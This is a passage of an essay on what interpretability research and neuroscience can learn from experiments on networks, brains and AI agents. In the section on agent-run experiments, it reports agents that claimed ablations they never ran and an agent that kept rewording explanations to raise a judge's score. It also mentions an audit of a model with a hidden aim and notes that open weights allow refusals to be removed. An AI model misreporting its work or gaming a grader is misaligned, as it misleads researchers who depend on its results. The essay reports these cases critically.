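The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on new kinds of request. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples. With about 20 features, the classifier fitted them and did well on new examples of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar kinds, where the researchers had expected it to beat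 the linear probe.

One feature can be insufficient on its own. In the counting network, for example, no threshold on h1 alone separates "exactly one input is on" from the other cases, but a threshold on h1 − 2·h2 does.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right ones. The second explanation is quite possible, since most of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data recovered few of the known features. Smith and colleagues' autoencoder certainly lost some information, because linear probes trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests than probes trained on the activations themselves.

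The autoencoder also exposed a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking at punctuation. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. But an autoencoder may not be needed to find such flaws either. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found them equally well with simpler methods. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until compared with a strong alternative.

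After these and other disappointing results, Smith's team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. They still expected the method to help researchers come up with hypotheses about puzzling behaviour, but they thought the field had invested too much in it.

Marks objected that the experiment is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find a model's real features. Even a perfect list of features might not make a better classifier, because a category people care about may depend on many of them. This seems right. Marks also argued that a linear probe doesn't count as interpretability if people use it only to sort requests and never examine the direction it found. People can train a very effective probe on the activations without learning anything about how the model represents harm, so for this task, at least, access was valuable even without that understanding.

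### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero has learned

In all these tests, the investigators looked for something that another person had put in the network or could label. A harder test is whether people can study a network and learn something that nobody knew.

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for chess ideas that people don't use and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

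AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some weaker ones it had considered. They then looked for a pattern v that used as few units as possible and gave a higher sum v·z along the preferred continuation than along the weaker ones, where z is the list of activations in one layer. If two units have activations of 3 and 1 in the preferred continuation and 1 and 1 in a weaker one, a pattern that uses only the first unit is enough, because the second unit's activation is the same in both. The researchers treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

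Most candidates were of no use for teaching, so the researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. Another AI system had to get better at similar positions after seeing examples of the concept, and the pattern had to contain information typical of AlphaZero's own games but missing from games between people. They then made puzzles from positions where the remaining concepts apply.

In one of these, White has an attack building against the black king, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers had no name for the idea and roughly described it as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

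The grandmasters first tried a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to some, and finally tried new ones. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the share of puzzles in which each player's answer agreed with AlphaZero's:

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their average rose from 24% to about 47%. But each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, including those used for teaching, so each percentage probably comes from 12 to 16 puzzles. The fourth player's gain could be a single puzzle, from 6 of 16 to 7 of 16.

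The study also had no control group. Some improvement might have come from practice, or from an easier second set. The players might also have learned that the obvious attacking move is usually wrong in these puzzles, which would raise their scores without teaching them any particular concept. To rule this out, the researchers could have had other grandmasters study positions chosen only because AlphaZero's move surprises people. Comparing the two groups would also have shown whether looking inside the network helped, because anyone who can run AlphaZero can find surprising moves without looking inside it. In the published version, Schut and colleagues conclude that they taught the grandmasters new chess concepts, though they also write, more cautiously, that the results "suggest an improvement".

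Even if the gains are real, it's hard to judge how completely the players understood the ideas behind the moves, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. The players learned from examples, without a verbal explanation, though their comments suggested that they grasped some of the ideas. A chess player can benefit from an intuition they can't put into words, but scientists usually have to explain their methods to other scientists, and they have no ready supply of puzzles to learn from.

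### Solutions that physicists can't follow

The same article quotes Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, who expects computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he also thinks that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

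Krenn's own work includes a case where people came to understand a computer's design. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to design instruments that detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. Their program adjusted hundreds of numbers in a very general arrangement of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters to make the detector more sensitive. It found 50 designs that outperform the best human one in simulations, even after the researchers tuned the human design for the same purpose. These designs raise the same difficulty as a trained network, though they didn't come from inside one, because the researchers could inspect every mirror and still had to work out why the arrangement was good.

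Part of the program simplified the designs by removing components and keeping each removal that left the sensitivity unchanged, much like an ablation. The researchers then studied several of the best designs by hand. In existing detectors, one laser beam splits and travels down two long arms. In most of the new designs they examined, each arm has its own laser and the light meets at a beam splitter in the corner, which leaves two outputs instead of one. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light has opposite signs in the two outputs, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign in both. In one design, a mirror closes off one output so that the laser light cancels and the signal adds. That design needs two 36-watt lasers, while the human design needs one 152-watt laser.

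## Checking the networks' predictions in living brains

Krenn's team could test each detector design in a simulation because physicists know the laws that govern lasers and mirrors. Neuroscientists have no such laws for the brain, so they have to compare a network with recordings from animals or people to find out whether it is a good model of vision or language. Even a network that we understand completely may work nothing like a brain.

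### Fitting responses and comparing similarities

An encoding model predicts a neuron's response to a stimulus s from the activations that s produces in a network:

r̂(s) = b + w1·a1(s) + w2·a2(s) + …

Here a1, a2 and so on are the activations of the units. The weights w1, w2 and so on are not part of the network. Researchers choose them by regression, so that the predictions come as close as possible to the recorded responses. A network often has more units than the experiment has stimuli, so some set of weights would fit the recordings perfectly, including the noise. Ridge regression is a common remedy. It minimises

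sum of (r(s) − r̂(s))² + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

which favours small weights. Researchers then check how well the predictions correlate with responses to stimuli that they left out of the fitting.

Suppose a neuron fires 5 spikes when exactly one of two lights is on, and 2 spikes otherwise. The middle units of the counting network fit these responses perfectly, with r̂ = 2 + 3·h1 − 6·h2, and so do those of the comparing network, with r̂ = 2 + 3·h1 + 3·h2. The two networks do the task differently, but we can't tell from these four stimuli which one is more like the brain. Setting both lights to half brightness could distinguish them, because the first model then predicts 5 spikes and the second predicts 2.

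Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't try to match units with neurons. For every pair of stimuli i and j, researchers calculate how different the two patterns of activity are, once in the network and once in the brain:

D(i, j) = distance between the pattern for i and the pattern for j

RSA score = correlation between D(network) and D(brain) over all pairs

In this example, the distances for the brain area are invented:

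| Pair of stimuli | Brain area | Counting network | Comparing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| no lights, first light | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| first light, both lights | 3 | 1.41 | 1 |
| no lights, both lights | 5 | 2.24 | 0 |
| RSA score | | 1.00 | −0.94 |

The comparing network scores badly because its middle units are inactive both when no lights are on and when both lights are on, while the brain area's responses differ most between those two cases.

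*Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* summarises studies in which a network's lower layers best predicted activity in early visual areas and its higher layers best predicted activity in later ones. Such results are a large part of why neuroscientists took networks seriously as models of the brain.

### Images designed to excite a neuron

A harder test is to use the network to design a new stimulus and then show it to an animal. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes the procedure:

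1. Record a neuron's responses to natural images and fit an encoding model to them.
2. Synthesise an image that should, according to the model, excite the neuron as much as possible.
3. Show the image to the animal and compare the response with the prediction.

The second step is much like synthesising an image to find out what an artificial unit responds to, except that the target is the model's prediction of a real neuron's response.

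Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT tested a network's predictions in 2019 in V4, an area about halfway along the monkey's visual pathway. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes the recordings from three macaques. The monkeys saw 640 greyscale images, each with an object such as a car or a face on an unrelated background. The researchers used the internal activity of AlexNet to predict the response at each recording site, then synthesised two kinds of image. One kind was intended to maximise a site's activity, and the other to excite one site while keeping activity at neighbouring sites low.

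*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* reports that in experiments of this kind, the neurons' responses to the synthetic images matched the predicted firing rates. The images were patterns of pixels, very different from the photographs of objects used to train AlexNet, so it would be hard to attribute the match to similar images in its training data.

The team's interest was partly practical. According to Medical Xpress' *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used* (2019), Bashivan hoped that a similar method might one day help treat mood disorders. DiCarlo says in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful." That seems right, but it also means this success isn't evidence that anyone understood AlexNet.

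Researchers can find images that excite a neuron without modelling the neuron. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a program showed macaques a batch of generated images, scored each one by how fast a chosen neuron fired, and used the scores to propose the next batch. Exciting a neuron is therefore not very impressive in itself. The 2019 result was impressive because the images came from a model fitted beforehand, without feedback from the neuron while they were being generated.

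A good control also helps in testing a model's predictions. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes using a model to design varied images that should all excite a given neuron. As a control, the researchers made random changes to the neuron's most exciting image. These control images were closer to that image, pixel by pixel, than the designed ones were, but they produced only 55% as much activity. The model had therefore captured which changes affect the neuron's response.

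### Sentences that excite or quiet the language network

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, ran a similar test on people. The language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond strongly to language and much less to other things. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences while an fMRI scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The researchers averaged the responses over the language network and all five people, then used ridge regression to predict this average from one layer of GPT2-XL.

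The predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the brain's responses to sentences left out of the fitting. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't reach 1. Tuckute and colleagues estimated the highest possible score, called the noise ceiling, at 0.56.

They next ran the model on about 1.8 million sentences and chose the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The first group included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and the second "We were sitting on the couch." New participants read these along with ordinary sentences, either mixed together or in separate blocks:

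| Presentation | People | "Drive" sentences | "Suppress" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed | 3 | 85.7% above ordinary sentences | 97.5% below |
| in blocks | 4 | 12.9% above | 56.6% below |

The predicted direction was correct both times, for sentences and people not used in the fitting. The size of the first effect is much less certain, because it was nearly seven times as large in one design as in the other and the groups were very small.

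A third attempt partly failed. Instead of searching for sentences, the researchers started with random ones and changed them step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. In two further participants, the sentences meant to raise the language network's activity did so by 57%, but those meant to lower it did not. Many of the altered sentences had turned into something like word lists, which the model had never been fitted to. More experiments on GPT2-XL could not have revealed this mistake, because the model predicted that the sentences would work.

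Tuckute and colleagues also wanted to know what kind of sentence the language network responds to. They had 3,600 people rate the sentences for properties such as grammar and plausibility, and used GPT2-XL to calculate how surprising each one was. Sentences that were surprising, ungrammatical or implausible produced stronger responses. Among the ordinary sentences, the response was most closely linked to how common people thought a sentence was (a correlation of −0.41). This short account helps predict responses to new sentences, so it adds to our understanding of the brain. But the researchers reached it by examining the sentences, without having to work out what GPT2-XL's units do.

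The encoding model also predicted well with BERT-large in place of GPT2-XL. GPT2-XL processes each word using only the words before it, while BERT-large uses the words on both sides. If both can predict brain responses, good predictions from one of them are weak evidence that the brain processes sentences the way that model does.

### A network trained on mouse brains

AlexNet and GPT2-XL learned to do a task, and researchers compared them with brains afterwards. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* calls such models task-driven and contrasts them with data-driven models, which researchers train directly on neural recordings.

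*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-driven model of the mouse visual cortex. The researchers recorded about 66,000 neurons in eight mice as the mice watched natural videos, for more than 900 minutes in total. They trained a network to predict every neuron's activity over time from the video and each mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. Most of the network is a core shared by all the mice. Each neuron has its own readout weights, which combine the core's outputs into a prediction for that neuron.

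To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and trained only the remaining parts. They scored the predictions by dividing their correlation with the recordings by an estimate of the highest correlation that noise would allow. Networks with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to score 0.65, while networks trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour.

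The advantage also held for types of stimulus absent from training, such as still images, flashing dots and moving noise. For drifting striped patches, the model reached 0.55 after 16 minutes of training on natural video, while a network without the shared core needed more than an hour.

To check these predictions, Wang and colleagues showed synthetic patterns to three mice from outside the original eight and measured which orientation each of about 30,000 neurons preferred. They then showed the same patterns to the model. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences in the model, the predicted and measured angles typically differed by 4°. For a broader group, 43% of the neurons, the difference was typically 7°.

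The model also predicted some anatomy, although it wasn't trained on anatomical data. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues used each neuron's 512 readout weights to predict its location and cell type. They identified the right visual area 68% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the right one of 11 cell types 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

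Cell types lie at different depths, and recordings get noisier further down, so the readout weights might have reflected only a neuron's depth. To check this, the researchers compared predictions from depth alone with predictions from depth and readout weights together. Adding the weights clearly improved the predictions. However, all the anatomical data come from a single mouse.

This is strong evidence that the model captures what the neurons respond to, but much weaker evidence about how the cortex produces those responses. Wang and colleagues removed parts of their network and found, for example, that the part handling running and pupil size improved accuracy by only 2.8%. That figure measures how much the part helps the model, and behaviour might affect the neurons more than this if the model makes poor use of the information.

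### The critics' case

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that good predictions of brain activity have misled researchers about how networks see. Most comparisons use a large, varied set of images and produce one overall score, so nobody knows which image properties the score depends on. Bowers and colleagues prefer controlled experiments, where researchers change one property of an image and check whether people and networks react the same way.

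Members of the group showed that a network can score well for the wrong reason. They trained one on photographs in which a small patch of pixels indicated the right category, and it learned to use the patches instead of the objects. They then compared it with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area important for recognising objects. They could raise or lower the network's RSA score by changing where they placed the patches. When the distances between patches matched how differently the monkeys' neurons responded to the categories, the network scored about as well as one trained on normal photographs.

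The scores are also poor at distinguishing between networks. Bowers and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Storrs and others in which networks with very different architectures predicted brain data about equally well. Even untrained networks often do fairly well, possibly because regression can find useful predictors in almost any rich enough set of activations. Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks whose activations varied along more dimensions predicted visual cortex better, regardless of their training or number of units. But Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an advantage for larger models in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*.

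Some of the problem was a shortage of data. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, used data from only three monkeys for its comparisons with inferotemporal cortex. One network ranked in the top 10 on one of Brain-Score's two tests for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and outside the top 110 on the other. When Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam used a more powerful fMRI design in 2021, they did not find the expected match between higher network layers and later visual areas.

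The most serious evidence in *Deep Problems* comes from controlled experiments:

| What researchers did | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| put an elephant's texture on a cat's shape | see a cat | mostly answered "elephant" |
| rearranged the parts of a silhouette, or made its outline jagged | find the rearranged version harder | found the jagged version harder |
| moved one part of an object from above another part to below it | treat it as a different object | treated it as the same object |
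| surrounded a target with one square, then added more squares | find the target easier to judge with more squares | showed no such improvement |
| gave random labels to about a million images of noise | could memorise far fewer | learned the labels |

These results are from 2022 or earlier, and newer networks may do better on some of the tests. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) repeats the third example and quotes the critics' explanation that such tests are rare because peer review rewards researchers for finding similarities between networks and people.

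The experiments are a good reason to reject the claim, common at the time, that these networks were the best models of how people recognise objects. They don't contradict the V4 result, because a network could predict what excites a V4 neuron and still combine that information quite differently from a monkey when recognising an object.

Supporters of networks replied in commentaries published with the article. Schrimpf and co-authors complained that the critics had offered no alternative models and avoided public benchmarks. The article names two alternatives, which both explain how people recognise objects by their parts and the relations between them. But neither can take a photograph as input, so neither can be scored on Brain-Score. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argued that networks are flexible enough to serve as a general framework for psychology, covering both the overall picture and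 individual findings.

### What a match can prove

Guest and Martin raise a problem that would remain even if networks passed all these tests. Different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability. For example, two clocks can look the same from outside even though one has clockwork inside and the other a microchip. You could use either clock to predict the other's time perfectly, but you couldn't learn how the clockwork works by opening the digital one.

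They find the following argument, often left implicit, in research that compares networks with brains:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what people do.
2. This model correlates with them.
3. So this model does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the clocks are a counterexample to the first premise, at least if "does what people do" means using the same mechanism. The reverse claim, that a model which does what people do will correlate with data from people, is much more plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

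Guest and Martin add that researchers don't apply the first premise consistently. If it were true, a network that clearly doesn't see as people do couldn't correlate with human data. Yet networks that correlate with human data can mistake a panda for a gibbon after a change to the image that no person would notice. Researchers usually respond by keeping the premise and suggesting improvements to the network.

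The reversed premise makes failures more informative than successes. If any model that works like a person must match the data, then a model that doesn't match them doesn't work like a person. Doerig and colleagues accept that networks fail in this way, but deny that the failures refute the whole approach. A prediction never depends on one idea alone:

If T and A1 and A2 and … and An, then O.

Here T is the theory, the A's are additional assumptions and O is what we should observe. For a network, the assumptions include its training images, its architecture and its learning rule. If we don't observe O, the theory or at least one assumption is wrong, but we can't deduce which. When planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Doerig and colleagues therefore see failed predictions as "signposts" to better models.

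They are right about the logic, but the same reply could protect any theory from any evidence. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, they accept a further condition, that a research programme must keep producing new predictions and that some of these must turn out to be correct. We can partly check this with the critics' own examples:

- *Texture.* Researchers changed the training images or the architecture, and networks relied more on shape. But they used local details of the shape, where people use the whole. A network trained to prefer shape also fell back on other cues, such as the colour of one segment, when it had to learn new objects.
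- *Memorising noise.* Adding noise to the units, narrowing the path from the input and limiting how active units could become made networks much better at learning real images than random ones, as people are. It didn't help them recognise degraded images.
- *Kinds of error.* Training on far more images, 400 million in one case, made networks' mistakes more like people's, though a large gap remained.

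The failures led to better models, but each improvement left a closely related problem unsolved. These results give reasonable support for continuing the research, but little for treating any of these networks as an accurate account of human vision.

### From the network to the brain

Experiments on a network can establish what its parts contribute to its behaviour. For instance, removing h2 shows what the counting network needs it for. A network can also show that a certain kind of mechanism is enough for a task. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (Ghosh and Butler, 2026), a review of how brains combine the senses, describes such models as attempts to capture how circuits "could" do this. We need evidence from the brain to learn whether it uses the same mechanism.

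Researchers first have to say which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the brain. An encoding model doesn't really do this, because it may predict one neuron from a mixture of thousands of units. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* notes that these mixtures are hard to interpret, even for someone who understands the network. It also describes a test in which Sexton and Love matched activity from different visual areas to different layers of a network and checked how well the network then categorised images. Even activity from early visual areas worked only when matched to a high layer, which is evidence against a simple pairing of layers with areas.

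The network's prediction must then differ from those of its rivals. Half brightness is a good test for the neuron that responds to exactly one light. If the neuron fires 5 spikes, we can reject the comparing network. The result is consistent with the counting network, but also with every other mechanism that predicts 5 spikes.

The experiments on V4, the language network and the mouse cortex all changed what an animal or person saw or read. They could show what makes neurons respond, but to test the steps in between directly, researchers would also have to change something inside the brain. Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever when exactly one light is on, and researchers silence the neurons that seem to correspond to h2. If the animal's brain works like the counting network, the animal should now also press the lever when both lights are on. Removing a single middle unit from the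 comparing network never causes that mistake.

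## Speed, cost and ethics of in-silico experiments

We can silence h2 in the counting network by changing one number, whereas silencing the matching neurons in an animal requires researchers to train it, operate on it and then find the right cells. With such differences in mind, Doerig and colleagues call in-silico experiments orders of magnitude faster than experiments on any brain and, "for now", free of ethical concerns. The claim about speed is easy to confirm for a single run of a network, but much harder to defend once we count the time people need to learn something from the runs.

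### Olah's list

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages that people who study artificial networks have over neuroscientists:

1. *Complete recordings.* They can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, with no noise and no fatigue, and go back to exactly the same units later.
2. *Weights as well as wiring.* A map of the connections in a brain doesn't show how strong they are, or even whether they excite or inhibit.
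3. *Fewer distinct units.* Many image networks use the same weights at every position in the picture. Human V1 has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study one by one.
4. *Synthesised inputs.* If a program builds an image to excite a unit, whatever appears in the image should be there because it raised the activation.
5. *Precise changes.* In one study, researchers blinded a game-playing network to a particular enemy and left its other skills intact.
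6. *A shared subject.* Every laboratory can study the same network. Olah's collaborators all know unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas even the neuroscientist who discovers an interesting neuron soon loses access to it.

Most of this has held up. The second advantage is real, but the size of a single weight can't be interpreted without knowing how the network scales the rest of the path. The third depends on the network. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 units for a single token, which is too many to study one by one. The fourth has held up least well, because synthesised images seem to have misled Olah's own collaborators about the unit for cat faces and car fronts.

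### A monkey and a processor

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from V1 and V4 in macaques. The monkeys kept their eyes on a spot for 2.1 seconds at a time while 15 images appeared, about 7 a second. Each session included 7,500 to 15,000 different images.

ResNet-50 is a fair comparison because the researchers used a version of it to model the V4 neurons. In a standard industry benchmark, one Nvidia H100 processor running ResNet-50 processed 81,292 images a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Clean Sweeps MLPerf AI Benchmarks With Hopper H100 GPU*. The H100 dates from 2022, so newer chips should be faster.

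| | Monkey | ResNet-50 on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Images per second | about 7 | about 81,000 |
| Time for 15,000 images | 35 minutes of steady looking | 0.2 seconds |
| Time for 1.28 million images | at least 85 sessions | 16 seconds |

The network is about 11,000 times faster than the monkey. The benchmark measures only how quickly the network labels images, and saving the activation of every unit would slow it down, perhaps a lot. But even if it ran a hundred times slower, it would still be about a hundred times faster than the monkey.

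In other ways the comparison understates the network's advantage, because it leaves out the monkey's surgery, training and rest, as well as neural noise. A neuron's response to the same picture varies, so researchers have to show some pictures repeatedly. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* describes sessions of about 1,000 trials with 15 images per trial, in which 75 test images appeared 40 to 50 times each. Those repeats took up 20–25% of the session. A network gives the same response every time, so researchers need to show it each picture only once.

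The claim about speed is correct for running a network, but it doesn't follow that we learn about brains 11,000 times faster. Karantzas and colleagues fitted a model to each neuron, ran 1.2 million photographs through the models, and found many neurons that one kind of visual feature excites and another suppresses. The search took little time, and they could never have shown a monkey that many pictures, but the models depended on recordings made from monkeys in real time. They also list their reliance on the models as the study's first limitation. The models were accurate enough to use for 98% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of those in V4. When the researchers checked each neuron's selectivity in the model against the recordings, the correlation was 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4.

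### When the network has to be trained again

Experiments that only run a trained network take the least time and computation. Testing a different architecture or different training images requires training a new network. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent trying out designs for image networks. The project took ten weeks and about 2,400 hours of processor time, and around 90% of the ten weeks went on training or waiting for a free machine. A typical run took about two and a half hours, long enough to put 700 million images through ResNet-50 at the benchmark's rate.

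One training run may not be enough either. The counting network and the comparing network could both come from the same recipe with different random starting weights, so a researcher who trained only one of them might report its method as the method such networks use. Olah's sixth advantage is that researchers who all study the same copy of InceptionV1 can build on one another's work, but some of what they learn may be peculiar to that copy. Doerig and colleagues list the effect of starting weights as something researchers can test. This means training, say, ten copies of a small image network instead of one, but almost nobody can afford to train a second copy of a large language model.

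### Experiments run by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents took over much of the work of planning and running such experiments. Goodfire sells an agent called Silico for $1,000 a month. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's co-founder Dan Balsam says the subscription covers five to ten experiments a week, which works out at roughly $23 to $46 each. Goodfire makes little money at that price, so the true cost may be higher.

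*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, from an agent that built networks instead of explaining them. The agent wrote each network's weights directly in code and was not allowed to train them. On 13 tasks with exact answers, such as sorting or finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the networks got every new test example right. The agent then described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session, given only the task and that description, built a replacement that also got everything right. This is close to the strictest kind of understanding, which is being able to write the algorithm by hand from a short description.

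However, the agent mostly used algorithms that people already knew. It did less well on language tasks, where no such algorithm exists. On one of these tasks, recognising paraphrases, its networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

Mehta and colleagues also had agents write a readable model of the human visual cortex. After 600 revisions, it calculated 9,996 features of an image using 14 kinds of explicit computation, such as measuring how sharply a contour bends. On brain scans from a different study, it predicted responses better than seven older readable models. Fresh sessions given only a 185-word summary rebuilt most of it, scoring 0.451, compared with the original's 0.488. All the experiments in the paper cost about $17,500.

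Agents have more trouble with networks that already exist. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find, among 131,072 sparse autoencoder features, the one that best represents a given concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent scored 65.82 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.56. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right text (92.91 for the best agent, 98.92 for the experts), but much worse at finding features that steer the model towards the concept (31.47 at best, against 57.75 for the experts). They often designed a sensible test and then misread the result. Newer models may well do better.

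In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that tests its own hypotheses about features, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Running it on all of the roughly 16,000 features in the autoencoder they used, which covers one layer of a small model, would cost between $6,000 and $27,000. It is also unclear how to score an explanation. The agent scored 81.6% on 27 features, compared with 83.8% for a simpler program that only uses examples and 67.6% for human experts.

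The experts' lower scores probably don't mean that they understood the features less well. For one feature, the simple program's explanation was "so far", which scored 97.5% when a judge used it to predict where the feature was active. An expert had noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The fuller description was harder for the judge to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent learned only how to get higher scores from the judge in such cases, and once used 45 attempts to reword an explanation for a gain of 2 points. The agent in *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* did improve on one-shot explanations, so the simpler method won't always do better.

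Comparing an agent's explanation of a circuit with that of the people who first studied it can also mislead, because the agent may have read their paper. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) raises this problem for well-known circuits, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) finds that agreement with human explanations can hide deeper failures. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes some agents that reported ablations they never ran, according to their own code.

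Somebody therefore has to check the work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work on optimization theory and physical science without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers expect to review in several months. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. The same problem applies to interpretability. People needed about a day to work out each circuit in OpenAI's sparse models. If an agent delivers ten experiments a week and each takes a person a day to check, one week's output takes that person ten days, and a faster processor won't shorten the checking.

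### Who can look inside

The researcher needs to have the network to do any of this. Storrs and Kriegeskorte noted in 2019 that many trained networks were available online. Most of the networks that neuroscientists use as models of vision are available this way. For example, anyone can download InceptionV1 and look at unit 4c:447.

Usually only the developer can run such experiments on the strongest commercial language models. Anthropic's researchers can swap "spider" for "ant" inside Claude, but outsiders usually see only its answers, so for them it is a black box in the strict sense. They can't repeat Anthropic's published experiments on Claude, and have to take the results on trust or try the method on another model. Lack of access may also have mattered in Anthropic's 2025 audit, where the only team without it failed to find the model's hidden aim.

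Models with published weights give researchers some of the access that closed models don't. Balsam says that the difference between open and closed models has narrowed considerably, and that Goodfire has repeated some of its work on models as large as Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But a model of that size needs a cluster of processors, which a university group may not have even if it can download the weights.

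Companies have a reason besides secrecy to keep weights private, because someone who can remove any part of a network can also remove whatever makes it refuse dangerous requests. Giving every researcher full access would also give it to everyone else. Balsam thinks removing those refusals does no harm in a small open model, but sees a quite different level of risk in a model with trillions of parameters that can act on its own.

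Outsiders can examine the responses of some monkeys' neurons more freely than those of the units in Claude. *THINGS Ventral stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD)*, by Papale, Wang and colleagues, contains neural responses from two macaques that looked at about 22,000 images, and anyone may download and reuse the recordings.

### What the animals go through

Karantzas and colleagues used three macaques and eight mice. They implanted titanium head posts and recording chambers in the monkeys, made 2-millimetre holes in the skull, and lowered a probe through the membrane around the brain. The mice also had head posts and got used to standing on a treadmill with their heads held still. On the day of recording, the researchers briefly anaesthetised each mouse and opened a 1-millimetre hole above its visual cortex.

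*Extracellular recording along macaque ventral visual pathway during natural image free viewing* (2024) describes a larger project, with 883 hours of recordings from 13 monkeys over 679 sessions. Olah, who cares intensely about animal welfare, admits that such experiments can be worth the suffering but is glad he doesn't have to make that judgement.

An experiment on a network avoids all of this. Such experiments may reduce the number of animals neuroscientists need, but there seem to be no figures that show whether they do. In the comparison above, the model made a new experiment possible rather than replacing an old one. The 85 or more sessions shouldn't be counted as sessions saved, because nobody would have put a monkey through them just to show it 1.28 million pictures.

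Sharing data is a more convincing way to reduce animal use. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* used recordings that Papale and colleagues had published, and involved no new animal experiments. Researchers can also use shorter recordings, as with the mouse cortex model, which needed less than half as much data from each new mouse. But models also create demand for new recordings. Karantzas and colleagues reused older data for V1 but made new recordings from V4 for their study.

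How much a network depends on animals varies with its purpose. People can train and study a language model without using animals. An image network such as ResNet-50 learns from photographs and needs brain recordings only to test whether it resembles a brain. A model of particular neurons can't be built without such recordings. Scanning human volunteers, as Mehta and colleagues did, avoids surgery, but fMRI can't pick out single neurons.

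### "For now"

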